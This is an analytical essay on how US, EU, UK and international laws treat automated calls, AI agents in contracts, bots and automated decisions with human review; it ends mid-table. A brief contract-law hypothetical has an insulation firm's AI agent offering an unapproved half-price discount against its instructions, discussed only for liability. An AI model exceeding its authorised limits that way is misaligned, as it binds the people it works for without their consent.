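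*FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports the group's argument that AI calls would reach more voters, in more languages, and make polls more accurate. These are real advantages of a system that can converse. A campaign could offer a voter a conversation in Vietnamese without finding a volunteer who speaks it, and the system could answer her questions, which a recording could not do.

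Opponents doubt that the petition's limits would restrict calls much. Rouzer points out that the cap applies to each caller, and an election involves many campaigns, committees and non-profits. If fifteen of them called voters in one district, a voter there could receive 45 calls in 30 days without any caller breaking the rule. The petition would also give a caller ten days to act on a request to stop, which is most of the last fortnight of a campaign. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that the change would create "a huge opportunity for abuse". Laws against voter intimidation and some kinds of deception would still apply, but they usually require proof of what the caller said, while the consent rule applies whatever the message.

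Club for Growth's comparison with parcel deliveries is weak, because somebody waiting for a parcel has ordered something. Its argument that political speech deserves strong protection is stronger. But an exemption for political calls would favour speech on one subject, and in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the TCPA's exemption for government-debt collection calls for that reason. A court could therefore strike down the political exemption even if the FCC granted it.

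The FCC asked for comments, the last due on 19 October, and Swenson reported that it could rule later that month. On 30 October, four days before the election, EPIC was still urging the agency to deny the petition and mentioned no decision. It is unclear whether the FCC has ruled since. Approval after 30 October would have come too late for most of the midterm campaign, but the request was not limited to one election.

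The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) also invited views on a petition about texts. Joe Shields wants the agency to declare that a texting platform is an autodialer if it employs "a perfunctory human being" only to click "send" on thousands of messages an hour. As in the soundboard dispute, firms argue that the rule does not apply because a person operates the system, although soundboard operators listened and chose which recordings to play. Shields is probably right that the clicking is a formality, but after *Duguid* he also has to show that the platform has a number generator.

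### How other laws describe the voice

The FTC, California, the European Union and the United Kingdom all restrict automated marketing calls, but they describe automation in different words. Two systems illustrate the differences. One is the insulation firm's conversational agent, which composes each reply and generates the sound during the call. The other is software that changes a live speaker's voice during the call, which a call-centre worker might use to soften her accent or a fraudster might use to impersonate a victim's daughter.

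Voice-changing software exposes a conflict in the FCC's reasoning under the TCPA. The agency wrote that cloned voices are artificial because nobody is speaking them, which would exclude the worker and the fraudster, who are both speaking. It also wrote that cloning is covered because it "artificially simulates a human voice", which would include the fraudster and perhaps the worker. A court could fairly find that the fraudster's victim hears an artificial voice. Finding the same whenever software removes an accent would be a stretch, and the court would then struggle to explain why noise reduction doesn't also make a voice artificial. The 2024 ruling sets no threshold for how much alteration makes a voice artificial.

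The FTC's phrase "prerecorded message" suited soundboards but fits a conversational agent badly, because no message exists before the call. In March 2024 the FTC affirmed that its rule protects people from AI-enabled scam calls, and the rule certainly covers an AI system that plays stored clips. To cover a system that generates each sentence during the call, the agency would have to argue that a prompt or a trained model is a kind of recording. After *Loper Bright*, a judge may not readily accept that argument. Other parts of the rule, such as its ban on misrepresentation, apply to any sales call and would cover a fraudulent one regardless of how the voice was produced.

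California's law regulates an "automatic dialing-announcing device", meaning equipment that stores or generates telephone numbers and can send a prerecorded message to them. Because the definition expressly includes stored numbers, the dispute that *Duguid* settled could not arise under it. Before the device plays its message, a person speaking in an "unrecorded, natural voice" must usually say who is calling and ask whether the recipient is willing to listen.

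In 2024 California amended this law to address AI. Since January 2025, the person introducing the message must also say so if it uses an artificial voice, which the amendment defines as one "generated or significantly altered using artificial intelligence". That definition would cover both the conversational agent and the fraudster's disguise, but the duty applies only to calls with a prerecorded message, and either system might not use one. The amendment clearly applies to a campaign that records an AI voice reading a speech and plays the recording to 50,000 people. It may not apply to an agent that talks to each of those people separately, although that use of AI is newer and recipients are more likely to mistake it for a person.

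The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing by "automated calling and communication systems without human intervention". This definition does not depend on recordings, so it covers conversational agents rather well. If uploading the call list and writing the agent's instructions counted as human intervention, the provision would cover nothing. The definition is harder to apply when a supervisor watches twenty AI calls on a screen and joins one for a minute. A firm might argue that a human intervened in that call, or even that the whole system has human intervention because the supervisor could have joined any call.

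For soundboards, the directive's wording probably leads to the opposite result from the American rulings. An operator who listens and picks every clip is intervening in the ordinary sense of the word. Her calls would fall under the directive's looser provision for other marketing calls, which lets each member state choose between requiring consent and letting people opt out. The two users of voice-changing software would also fall outside the stricter provision, because a person is speaking.

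The United Kingdom's 2003 rules implement the same directive in different words, and the country kept them after leaving the EU. They define an automated calling system as one that can automatically start a sequence of calls and transmit "sounds which are not live speech". The insulation firm's agent appears to meet this definition, because the software dials the list and its voice is not live speech unless a court rules that a machine can speak live.

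However, the British prohibition applies only to marketing communications "comprising recorded matter" that the caller sends through such a system. That phrase covers a soundboard clip but not, at least in ordinary English, a sentence that the agent has just generated. The firm could therefore own an automated calling system and still argue that the prohibition does not apply to generated speech. A regulator could reply that the audio is recorded because it exists briefly as data before transmission, but that reasoning would make every digital phone call a recording.

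The likely results are as follows, though several of them rest on the wording alone:

| Rule and its key words | Soundboard | Conversational agent | Live speaker with an altered voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCPA: "artificial or prerecorded voice" | Covered, according to the FCC and *Braver* | Covered, according to the FCC | Unclear; likelier for a clone than for an accent |
| FTC: "prerecorded message" | Covered, according to FTC staff | Doubtful if it stores no clips | Probably not |
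| California: device sending a "prerecorded message" | Probably | Doubtful | Probably not |
| EU: "without human intervention" | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |
| UK: "recorded matter" and sounds "not live speech" | Probably, if the system dials automatically | Doubtful | Probably not |

No rule in the table clearly separates the worker who softens her accent from the fraudster who imitates a daughter's voice. The TCPA comes closest, but only if a court follows the FCC's remark about simulation and ignores its remark about nobody speaking. The difference is that the fraudster is pretending to be somebody else. A lawmaker worried about that could forbid the impersonation without describing the voice.

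## Contract and bot laws that depend on no person taking part

Restrictions on marketing calls give a firm a reason to keep its system outside the definition of automation, but in contract law a business usually wants its software to meet the definition. When one computer orders goods from another and no employee reviews the order, a party who regrets the deal could argue that nobody agreed to it. Legislators responded by giving legal effect to transactions that no person had reviewed.

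The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. A model statute has force only where a legislature enacts it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has enacted UETA.

### Electronic agents

The UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, "without review or action by an individual". A transaction is an "automated transaction" if no individual ordinarily reviews the records on at least one side. Ordering a book from a website is therefore an automated transaction, even if the buyer reads the page carefully, because the bookseller's machine takes and confirms the order.

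Section 14 of the UETA allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. It also allows an electronic agent to form one with a person. If the insulation firm's agent books a paid survey with a homeowner, the firm cannot escape the booking by showing that no employee knew about it. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms. The UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

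In 1999 the drafters assumed that this kind of software could do only what its programming allowed. They added in a comment that, within the useful life of the Act, AI might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted a 1996 law review article's description of computers that could learn from experience and devise new instructions for themselves. If such agents appeared, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities.

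Courts do not have to follow a drafters' comment, but this one makes it hard to argue that software stops being an electronic agent because it learns. The same comment describes an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, whose user is generally responsible for the results, but the drafters did not explain whether greater autonomy should change that.

### Ten lamps instead of one

If a woman wants one $40 desk lamp but receives ten and a $400 bill, her right to cancel under the UETA depends on who made the mistake and whose software she was using.

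She may have typed "10" by accident on the store's own website. Section 10 lets an individual cancel the effect of such a slip if the other side's electronic agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. A screen asking her to confirm ten lamps for $400 would defeat her claim. Without that screen, she can cancel only if she promptly tells the store about the error, takes reasonable steps to return the lamps, and has not used or benefited from them. She may have lost the right to cancel if she has plugged one in.

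Suppose a shopper asks her AI agent for one lamp and it orders ten. The right to cancel a purchase because of an error covers only a mistake that a person makes herself while dealing with software that acts for the other side. This shopper made no mistake, and the agent was working for her. The drafters' comment treats a mistake by the software itself as a system error, to which this right does not apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* therefore reads the rule too broadly when it suggests that people can cancel purchases by such agents if they had no opportunity to correct the error, even when the error was their own.

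She might still benefit from an agreed checking procedure. For example, a shopping platform's terms might require the store to query any order for more than three of one item. If the store skipped a query that would have exposed the mistake, she can cancel the order. But if the store sent the query and her agent replied that ten was correct, the procedure has not caught the mistake. A confirmation step protects her much less when the software that made the mistake also answers the query.

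If no procedure helps her, the general law of mistake applies. Her best argument would usually be that the store had reason to know of the error. An order for ten thousand lamps to a private flat should make a seller suspicious, but ten lamps could be for a small office. She would probably owe the $400 unless the store's returns policy was more generous than the law.

The result is harder to predict if she typed "10" into the shopping agent herself. She made the error, but if the agent was hers, she was not dealing with another person's agent. Some retailers complicate this by supplying the agent. Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, for example, sends a customer's payment and address details to other merchants. A court might treat that system as the agent of Amazon, the customer or the merchant, and the customer's right to cancel could depend on which it chose.

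### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". According to UNCITRAL's official guide (2025), the word "necessary" keeps a system within the definition even when somebody supervises it. European marketing law uses the phrase "without human intervention", which omits "necessary", so it is unclear whether that law covers AI calls when a supervisor is watching twenty of them.

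The model law also covers both deterministic systems, which always produce the same output from the same input, and non-deterministic ones. The random sampling that might make a language model count as an autodialer therefore does not affect whether the model law covers it. UNCITRAL deliberately left out the terms "artificial intelligence" and "autonomous", the second because it might imply that software has an independent will.

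Article 7 attributes each action to a person. The parties can agree on a procedure for doing this, and otherwise the action is attributed to whoever "uses the system for that purpose". A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected outcome is not enough to undo the attribution, so the order for ten lamps is the shopper's.

Article 8, which countries may leave out, might let her avoid the consequences. The store cannot rely on the order if she could not reasonably have expected it and the store knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. The second condition is hard to meet, for the same reason as under the American law of mistake. The parties can also agree otherwise, so a store could try to exclude Article 8 in its terms, subject to any consumer protection law. The UETA does not let a contract remove the law of mistake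 or a person's right to correct their own errors.

Like the UETA, the model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the model law along with other recent UNCITRAL laws.

Both contract definitions suit generative agents better than the autodialer definition does, because they depend on whether a person has to check an action, not on how the software chooses it. An agent that picks a lamp after comparing forty reviews qualifies as easily as a program that reorders stock when ten boxes are left.

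These laws can also define automation broadly with less risk. If the UETA's definition of an electronic agent covers too much, the usual result is a contract that would have been valid anyway, whereas an overly broad autodialer definition could leave ordinary phone owners owing $500 a message. A shopper who approves each purchase may not be using an electronic agent, but then she has agreed to the purchase herself. A legislature that copied the definition into a ban would lose this advantage, because people would have a reason to argue about how much human review was enough to avoid the ban.

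### Intent, mistake and disobeyed instructions

A contract normally requires each side to intend to make it. The UETA's drafters wrote that when machines are involved, this intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". That works well for a manufacturer that programs its own computer to reorder parts. It works less well for a shopping agent, because one company may have trained the model and another built the service, while the shopper typed a sentence. UNCITRAL attributes the order to the user, which is sensible because the store needs to know who has to pay. But a court may still need to know what the user intended. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, then left the question to judges.

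The law of mistake is harder to apply when the store also uses an agent, because nobody there saw the order. A judge could ask what a human sales assistant would have noticed, or what information the store's system received. If the shopper's agent wrote that she needed "a lamp for her desk", the second approach would give her a fairly good argument. Article 8 allows either approach because it covers what the store should have known, but it doesn't explain how to apply that test to software.

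The other condition in Article 8 has a similar weakness, because everyone who uses an AI agent has reason to expect occasional mistakes, and the provider has probably warned them. If a general warning made every mistake foreseeable, Article 8 would rarely help users of the unpredictable systems UNCITRAL mainly wrote it for. It is better to ask whether this shopper could have expected this particular order. UNCITRAL's guide supports that reading, since it refers to the circumstances of the particular action.

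An agent may also act against its instructions. Suppose the insulation firm requires a manager's approval for every discount, but its agent offers a homeowner half price and she accepts. If a human salesman had done this, the firm could argue that he had no authority to make the offer, though the homeowner might reply that the firm had made him appear to have it. The UETA treats the agent as a tool, which has no authority to exceed, so the offer is the firm's own. The firm could therefore have less protection when its software makes an unapproved offer than when an employee does. That seems fair when the homeowner cannot see the instructions and the firm could have blocked discounts in the software.

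Better communication between agents could reduce the problem. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols for telling a merchant what a customer has authorised an agent to buy. If the shopper's agent had sent a limit of one lamp and $50, a store that accepted an order for ten lamps would struggle to claim it had no reason to suspect a mistake.

The body that drafted the UETA, now called the Uniform Law Commission, announced seven new committees in February 2026, according to its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026). Their subjects include deed fraud and the ownership of pets after divorce, but none concerns AI agents. The closest is a joint project on who bears the losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers.

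Most disputes about agents' purchases seem yet to come. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, published in April 2026 by the arbitration organisation AAA-ICDR, summarises a paper by the organisation's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect courts to use doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. This may be too pessimistic for simple purchases. Existing law gives a reasonably clear answer about the ten lamps, although it may not be the one the shopper wants.

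### California's bot law

California's 2018 bot disclosure law restricts the use of bots, which it defines as automated online accounts where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". The word "result" is a poor choice because every automated post is ultimately the result of a person.

Suppose a campaign worker tells an agent to run an account under the name Dana and persuade local people to vote against a school tax. Over a week, the agent writes and publishes 400 posts. The posts are the result of a person in that she started the process, but if one instruction were enough, the law would cover almost nothing, not even the scripted bots of 2018, whose operators often wrote every message in advance. A court would do better to ask whether a person contributed to the individual posts. By that test, the Dana account is a bot, and more clearly so than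 a scripted account.

Now suppose the worker approves each draft before it appears. At three seconds a draft, she can approve all 400 in twenty minutes. No post appears without her decision, so she has a good argument that the account is not a bot, although voters see the same posts from the same invented person. The FCC's consumer bureau accepted similar clicking on texting platforms in 2020. A test based on whether she exercised judgement would better fit the law's purpose, but it would be difficult to prove whether she did.

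She could also write some of the posts herself. If 120 of the 400 are hers, it is hard to describe "substantially all" of the account's posts as automated. The law would then not cover the other 280 either, because it classifies the account as a whole, not each message.

Operating what is clearly a bot is still lawful unless the operator has the required intent. *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, summarises the offence. The operator must intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the message's content, and must be trying to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. If all of Dana's claims about the school tax are true, the worker might not break the law by pretending that Dana exists. Disclosing the bot also avoids liability.

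AB 410, introduced in 2025, would have replaced this intent test with a general duty to disclose, but in June 2026 the committee still listed the original offence as existing law. Without that test, the definition of a bot would matter more, because an operator who approved drafts could no longer rely on a lack of intent and would have more reason to argue that the account was not a bot.

### AI-generated public comments

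The bot law does not cover someone who uses AI to influence a public agency, because that involves neither a sale nor an election. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area was considering a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, which a consultant had sent through an AI-powered advocacy platform. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three had not written to the agency and knew nothing about the messages. The authority's board rejected the plan seven to five, as Planning Magazine reports.

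Senator Christopher Cabaldon cited this episode in support of SB 1159. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect in January 2027. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it in either chamber. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes a new rule that comments at local government meetings "must come from real people, not AI bots".

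GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) describes a law that stops "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots, whether physical or digital" from counting as a "person" or "member of the public" under seven groups of rules, including those on local meetings, public records and environmental review. The law defines artificial intelligence by its ability to infer how to generate outputs, but doesn't define an autonomous agent or a robot.

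The effect of this exclusion is unclear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that no agency was treating AI systems as people. An analysis from the California Legislature had identified a different danger, that agentic AI would let "any individual" flood public offices with the click of a button. That individual is still a person under the new definition, and so is a company that sends records requests through an AI agent, because the Public Records Act still counts corporations as persons. Including corporations is hard to reconcile with the legislature's finding that participants in government must have consciousness and moral agency.

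The law also protects people who use AI for their own dealings with an agency, including people with disabilities who rely on assistive technology, as long as the "volume and frequency" of their activity stays reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person. This is a better test than whether a human approved each message, because an office can count what it receives. But the law doesn't specify what to count. A researcher who asks all 58 California counties for the same record sends 58 requests, but only one to each office. The First Amendment Coalition, which opposed the bill, feared that it would deter this kind of research and that agencies might dismiss real people as AI.

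Agencies may use verification tools to check for AI, but these may not help much. The committee described the tools required by the state's AI Transparency Act as covering images, audio and video, but most of the disputed comments were emails. Oakland Privacy, another opponent, noted that people may comment at local meetings under an alias, so officials can't simply check everyone's identity.

A separate section of SB 1159 addresses the Los Angeles episode more directly. It forbids knowingly using AI to "falsely represent that a natural person" appeared before an agency, sent it information or otherwise dealt with it. A consultant who used AI to submit comments in residents' names without their consent would break this rule even if an employee had read and approved every message. A resident who asked an agent to write and send her own objection would not break it. The rule still depends on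 the technology used, because it would not cover a consultant who forged the same letters with an ordinary mail-merge program.

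## Laws that apply only when no human makes the decision

Some laws protect people from automated decisions, such as the refusal of a loan or a job, only if no human took a real part in the decision. A firm that adds a human reviewer may therefore have fewer legal duties, much as California's bot law may not apply when a campaign worker approves a bot's posts. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

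Article 22 works as a prohibition, despite the word "right", so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

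Under Article 22, human involvement both keeps a decision outside the article and is the remedy for people whose cases fall within it. An applicant rejected by software alone has the right to have a person review her case. But if a clerk approved the rejection without reading her application, and that approval counts as human involvement, she loses that right. European data-protection regulators warned in 2018 guidance that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

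### A credit score as a decision

The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR had long concerned lawyers, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) first ruled on the article's scope in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders.

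In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders it supplied made the decisions.

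On that view, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low.

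The court gave "decision" a broad meaning, so that the relevant step was one in which no person took part. It did not reinterpret "solely" or hold that a bank employee who refuses a loan is part of an automated process. This approach is useful for generative agents, which often narrow the options long before anyone approves the outcome.

However, Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. The CJEU did not say how often banks must follow a score for it to count as a decision. Suppose one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60. The same calculation might be a decision when the first bank buys it but not when the second does, and the agency may not know how either bank uses it.

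The court also stressed that three parties were involved. An employer that runs its own screening software has both the score and the means to explain it, so one reason for the ruling does not apply. A court could still apply the ruling to that employer, since the software may influence the outcome just as strongly.

### The British test and the proposed EU change

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

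The Act makes it harder to rely on a token reviewer, but it also loosens the restrictions on fully automated decisions. Firms may now use software alone to make most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The stricter prohibition remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. British firms therefore have less to gain by pretending that a person made the decision.

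The European Commission proposed its own change in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Article 22 would have permitted automated decisions under certain conditions, rather than prohibiting them with exceptions. The change would have let a firm treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that human intervention might become a formality in employment and credit.

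The first compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has also adopted a position, and that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Until the two sides agree on a text, Article 22 continues to apply as the CJEU interpreted it in 2023.

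### Employers and agencies that classify themselves

A bank or employer usually knows better than anyone else how much its staff contribute to a decision. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, relies on that knowledge. It covers hiring and promotion tools that produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

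The city's rules interpret "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. They cover an employer that relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer might give 30 per cent of the weight to a software score for CVs, 30 per cent to a software score for video interviews and 40 per cent to a manager's rating. Software accounts for 60 per cent of the result, but if the employer counts the two scores as separate criteria, it can argue that neither tool is covered because each score has less weight than the manager's rating.

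*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit. The others did not necessarily break the law, because an employer that posted nothing may have used no software, or may have used it and concluded that its managers' judgement carried more weight than the software's output. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing has broken the law.

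The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Their figure is uncertain too, but it suggests that the department was missing problems visible even from outside.

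California had a similar problem with its own agencies. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) describes a 2023 law that requires the state's Department of Technology to inventory the "high-risk automated decision systems" that agencies use or propose to use. The department asked nearly 200 state bodies, and none declared a high-risk system.

CalMatters reporters questioned that result in 2025. The prison service used software to score how likely people were to reoffend, and the state's unemployment agency had used automated fraud scores. In late 2020 that agency paused payments on 1.1 million claims, about 600,000 of which later proved legitimate.

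The inventory law covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretionary decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The word "assist" makes it broader than Article 22, and a score that leads an official to stop someone's benefits seems to fit. But each agency had to judge whether its software assisted a decision or merely supplied information, and whether pausing a payment was a decision at all. An agency that regarded its staff as the decision-makers could easily report that it had none of these systems, and the department relied on those reports.

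### Do reviewers correct the software?

Laws that exempt decisions with human involvement assume that a person will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found little evidence for that assumption, because people often could not perform the oversight required of them. Green also argued that requiring a reviewer can make a faulty system seem acceptable, and proposed requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt a system.

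Later experiments support Green's doubts. Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. People who had no AI recommendations, or recommendations without racial bias, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one racial group, participants favoured the same group up to 90 per cent of the time. The participants were not filling real jobs, so they may have taken less care than a manager would, though a manager with hundreds of applications has less time for each one.

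Professionals can also defer to automated recommendations that are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 82 and 46 per cent for the most experienced. In an experiment on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory system's recommendations as a fair one's.

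Reviewers can do better if they have information the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff did not know about the fault, but they followed the recommendation less often when the displayed score was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

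This makes "meaningful" involvement difficult to measure from outside. If an agent is right in 95 of 100 cases, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 95 times and someone who approves everything will agree 100 times, so agreement rates barely distinguish them. A regulator would learn more by inserting known errors into the queue, as the mammography researchers did, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

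### The 2026 laws in Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that date.

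Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, can apply even when a human makes the decision. Its main duties begin when software "materially influences" a consequential decision in a field such as employment, lending or housing. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. An employer can't avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer, because the software can still influence the reviewer's decision.

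Human review is a remedy after an adverse outcome. The deployer must describe the decision and the software's role within thirty days of that outcome. The person affected can then ask for incorrect data to be corrected and for "meaningful human review", but the deployer must provide the review only to the extent "commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant evidence available and must not "default to the system output". These requirements are far more specific than the British test, which largely leaves regulators and courts to decide what "meaningful" means.

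Some exclusions still depend on what kind of software the deployer uses. A spreadsheet that needs human analysis falls outside the law unless it uses machine learning or a language model. Tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer can also fall outside it. An employer might therefore replace its agent's ranking with a two-line summary of each applicant. If a summary omits an applicant's ten years of relevant experience, it could harm her chances as much as a low score would. She could argue that choosing what to leave out is an inference that influenced the result, but this is harder to prove than the influence of a ranking.

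California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from using an automated system to break employment or civil rights laws, infer an employee's protected status, such as race or disability, or predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. An employer also may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies "primarily" on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, and it cannot use the output if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data the system used about them.

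The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". An earlier version, analysed in April in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), required human review even when a system only assisted the decision. Under the final wording, an employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by showing that the software's output was only secondary in the decision.

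The corroboration rule is also weak because it lets the reviewer rely only on the data that produced the output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery driver for twelve late deliveries. A supervisor can corroborate the recommendation by counting the late deliveries in the log, without learning that a bridge closure caused them. The child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania did well partly because they had information beyond the score.

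SB 947 deals better with proof. Once someone enforcing the law shows that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. This puts the burden on the party with the records, whereas consumers in the autodialer cases had to find evidence of a number generator. But the provision is carelessly drafted. It refers first to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the duties apply to a "disciplinary or termination decision". An employer could argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal, although a court would probably treat the difference as a drafting error.

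Both American definitions seem to cover generative agents, though there is one doubt about California's. It requires a "simplified output", which includes a score, classification or recommendation. An agent that concludes "dismiss" has clearly produced one, but a balanced four-page memo on an employee's performance may not count as "simplified", even if the manager reads only the last paragraph.

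### Five hundred applicants and two minutes

Suppose the insulation firm advertises for a surveyor and receives 500 applications. Its agent reads them, emails some applicants with questions, ranks everyone and proposes 20 for interview. A manager approves all 20 after two minutes, an average of six seconds per name, without considering the other 480 applicants.

Under the GDPR, the rejections are very probably automated decisions. The manager could have changed the list but had no real influence on who was left off it. Even if a court counted her approval as human involvement, it could follow the SCHUFA ruling and treat the agent's ranking as the decision.

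The firm would then need an exception. Consent is a weak basis, because applicants may feel unable to refuse a prospective employer. The firm could argue that automation was necessary to enter into an employment contract, and under the 2018 guidance this might be true for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. But the manager could read 500 applications in 25 hours at three minutes each, so the firm would struggle to show necessity. The Commission's proposed change to Article 22 would have removed this difficulty.

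The result would probably be the same under the British test of human involvement, because two minutes spent on 500 people is not meaningful involvement and the agent profiled all of them. The firm could still use the agent lawfully if it provided the safeguards. If the agent used sensitive data, such as a disability that an applicant mentioned, the stricter rules would apply.

In New York City, the agent's ranking was effectively the only criterion, so the firm would need a bias audit and would have to notify candidates. Colorado's law would apply regardless of the manager's two minutes, and all 480 rejected applicants would be entitled to an explanation within thirty days. If a tenth of them asked for human review and each review took fifteen minutes, the reviews would take twelve hours in total. It is unclear whether that is "commercially reasonable" for a single vacancy, and the state's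 attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the subject.

SB 947's rules on reliance would not apply, because they cover discipline and dismissal but not hiring. Separate regulations from California's privacy agency, which cover hiring decisions made without human involvement, may apply from January 2027. SB 947's rules would apply if the agent had ranked 500 employees and the manager had approved 20 dismissals. The firm might say it did not rely solely on the agent because the manager approved the list. But the firm would still have relied primarily on the agent without corroborating anything, so the manager's two minutes would not help its case. At $500 a violation, the civil penalty for 20 dismissals might be $10,000.

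The results look different if the manager reads every file for three minutes, compares it with the agent's ranking and changes the list where she disagrees:

| Law | Approves the list in two minutes | Reads all 500 files |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Very probably applies | Probably does not apply |
| UK, 2025 Act | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |
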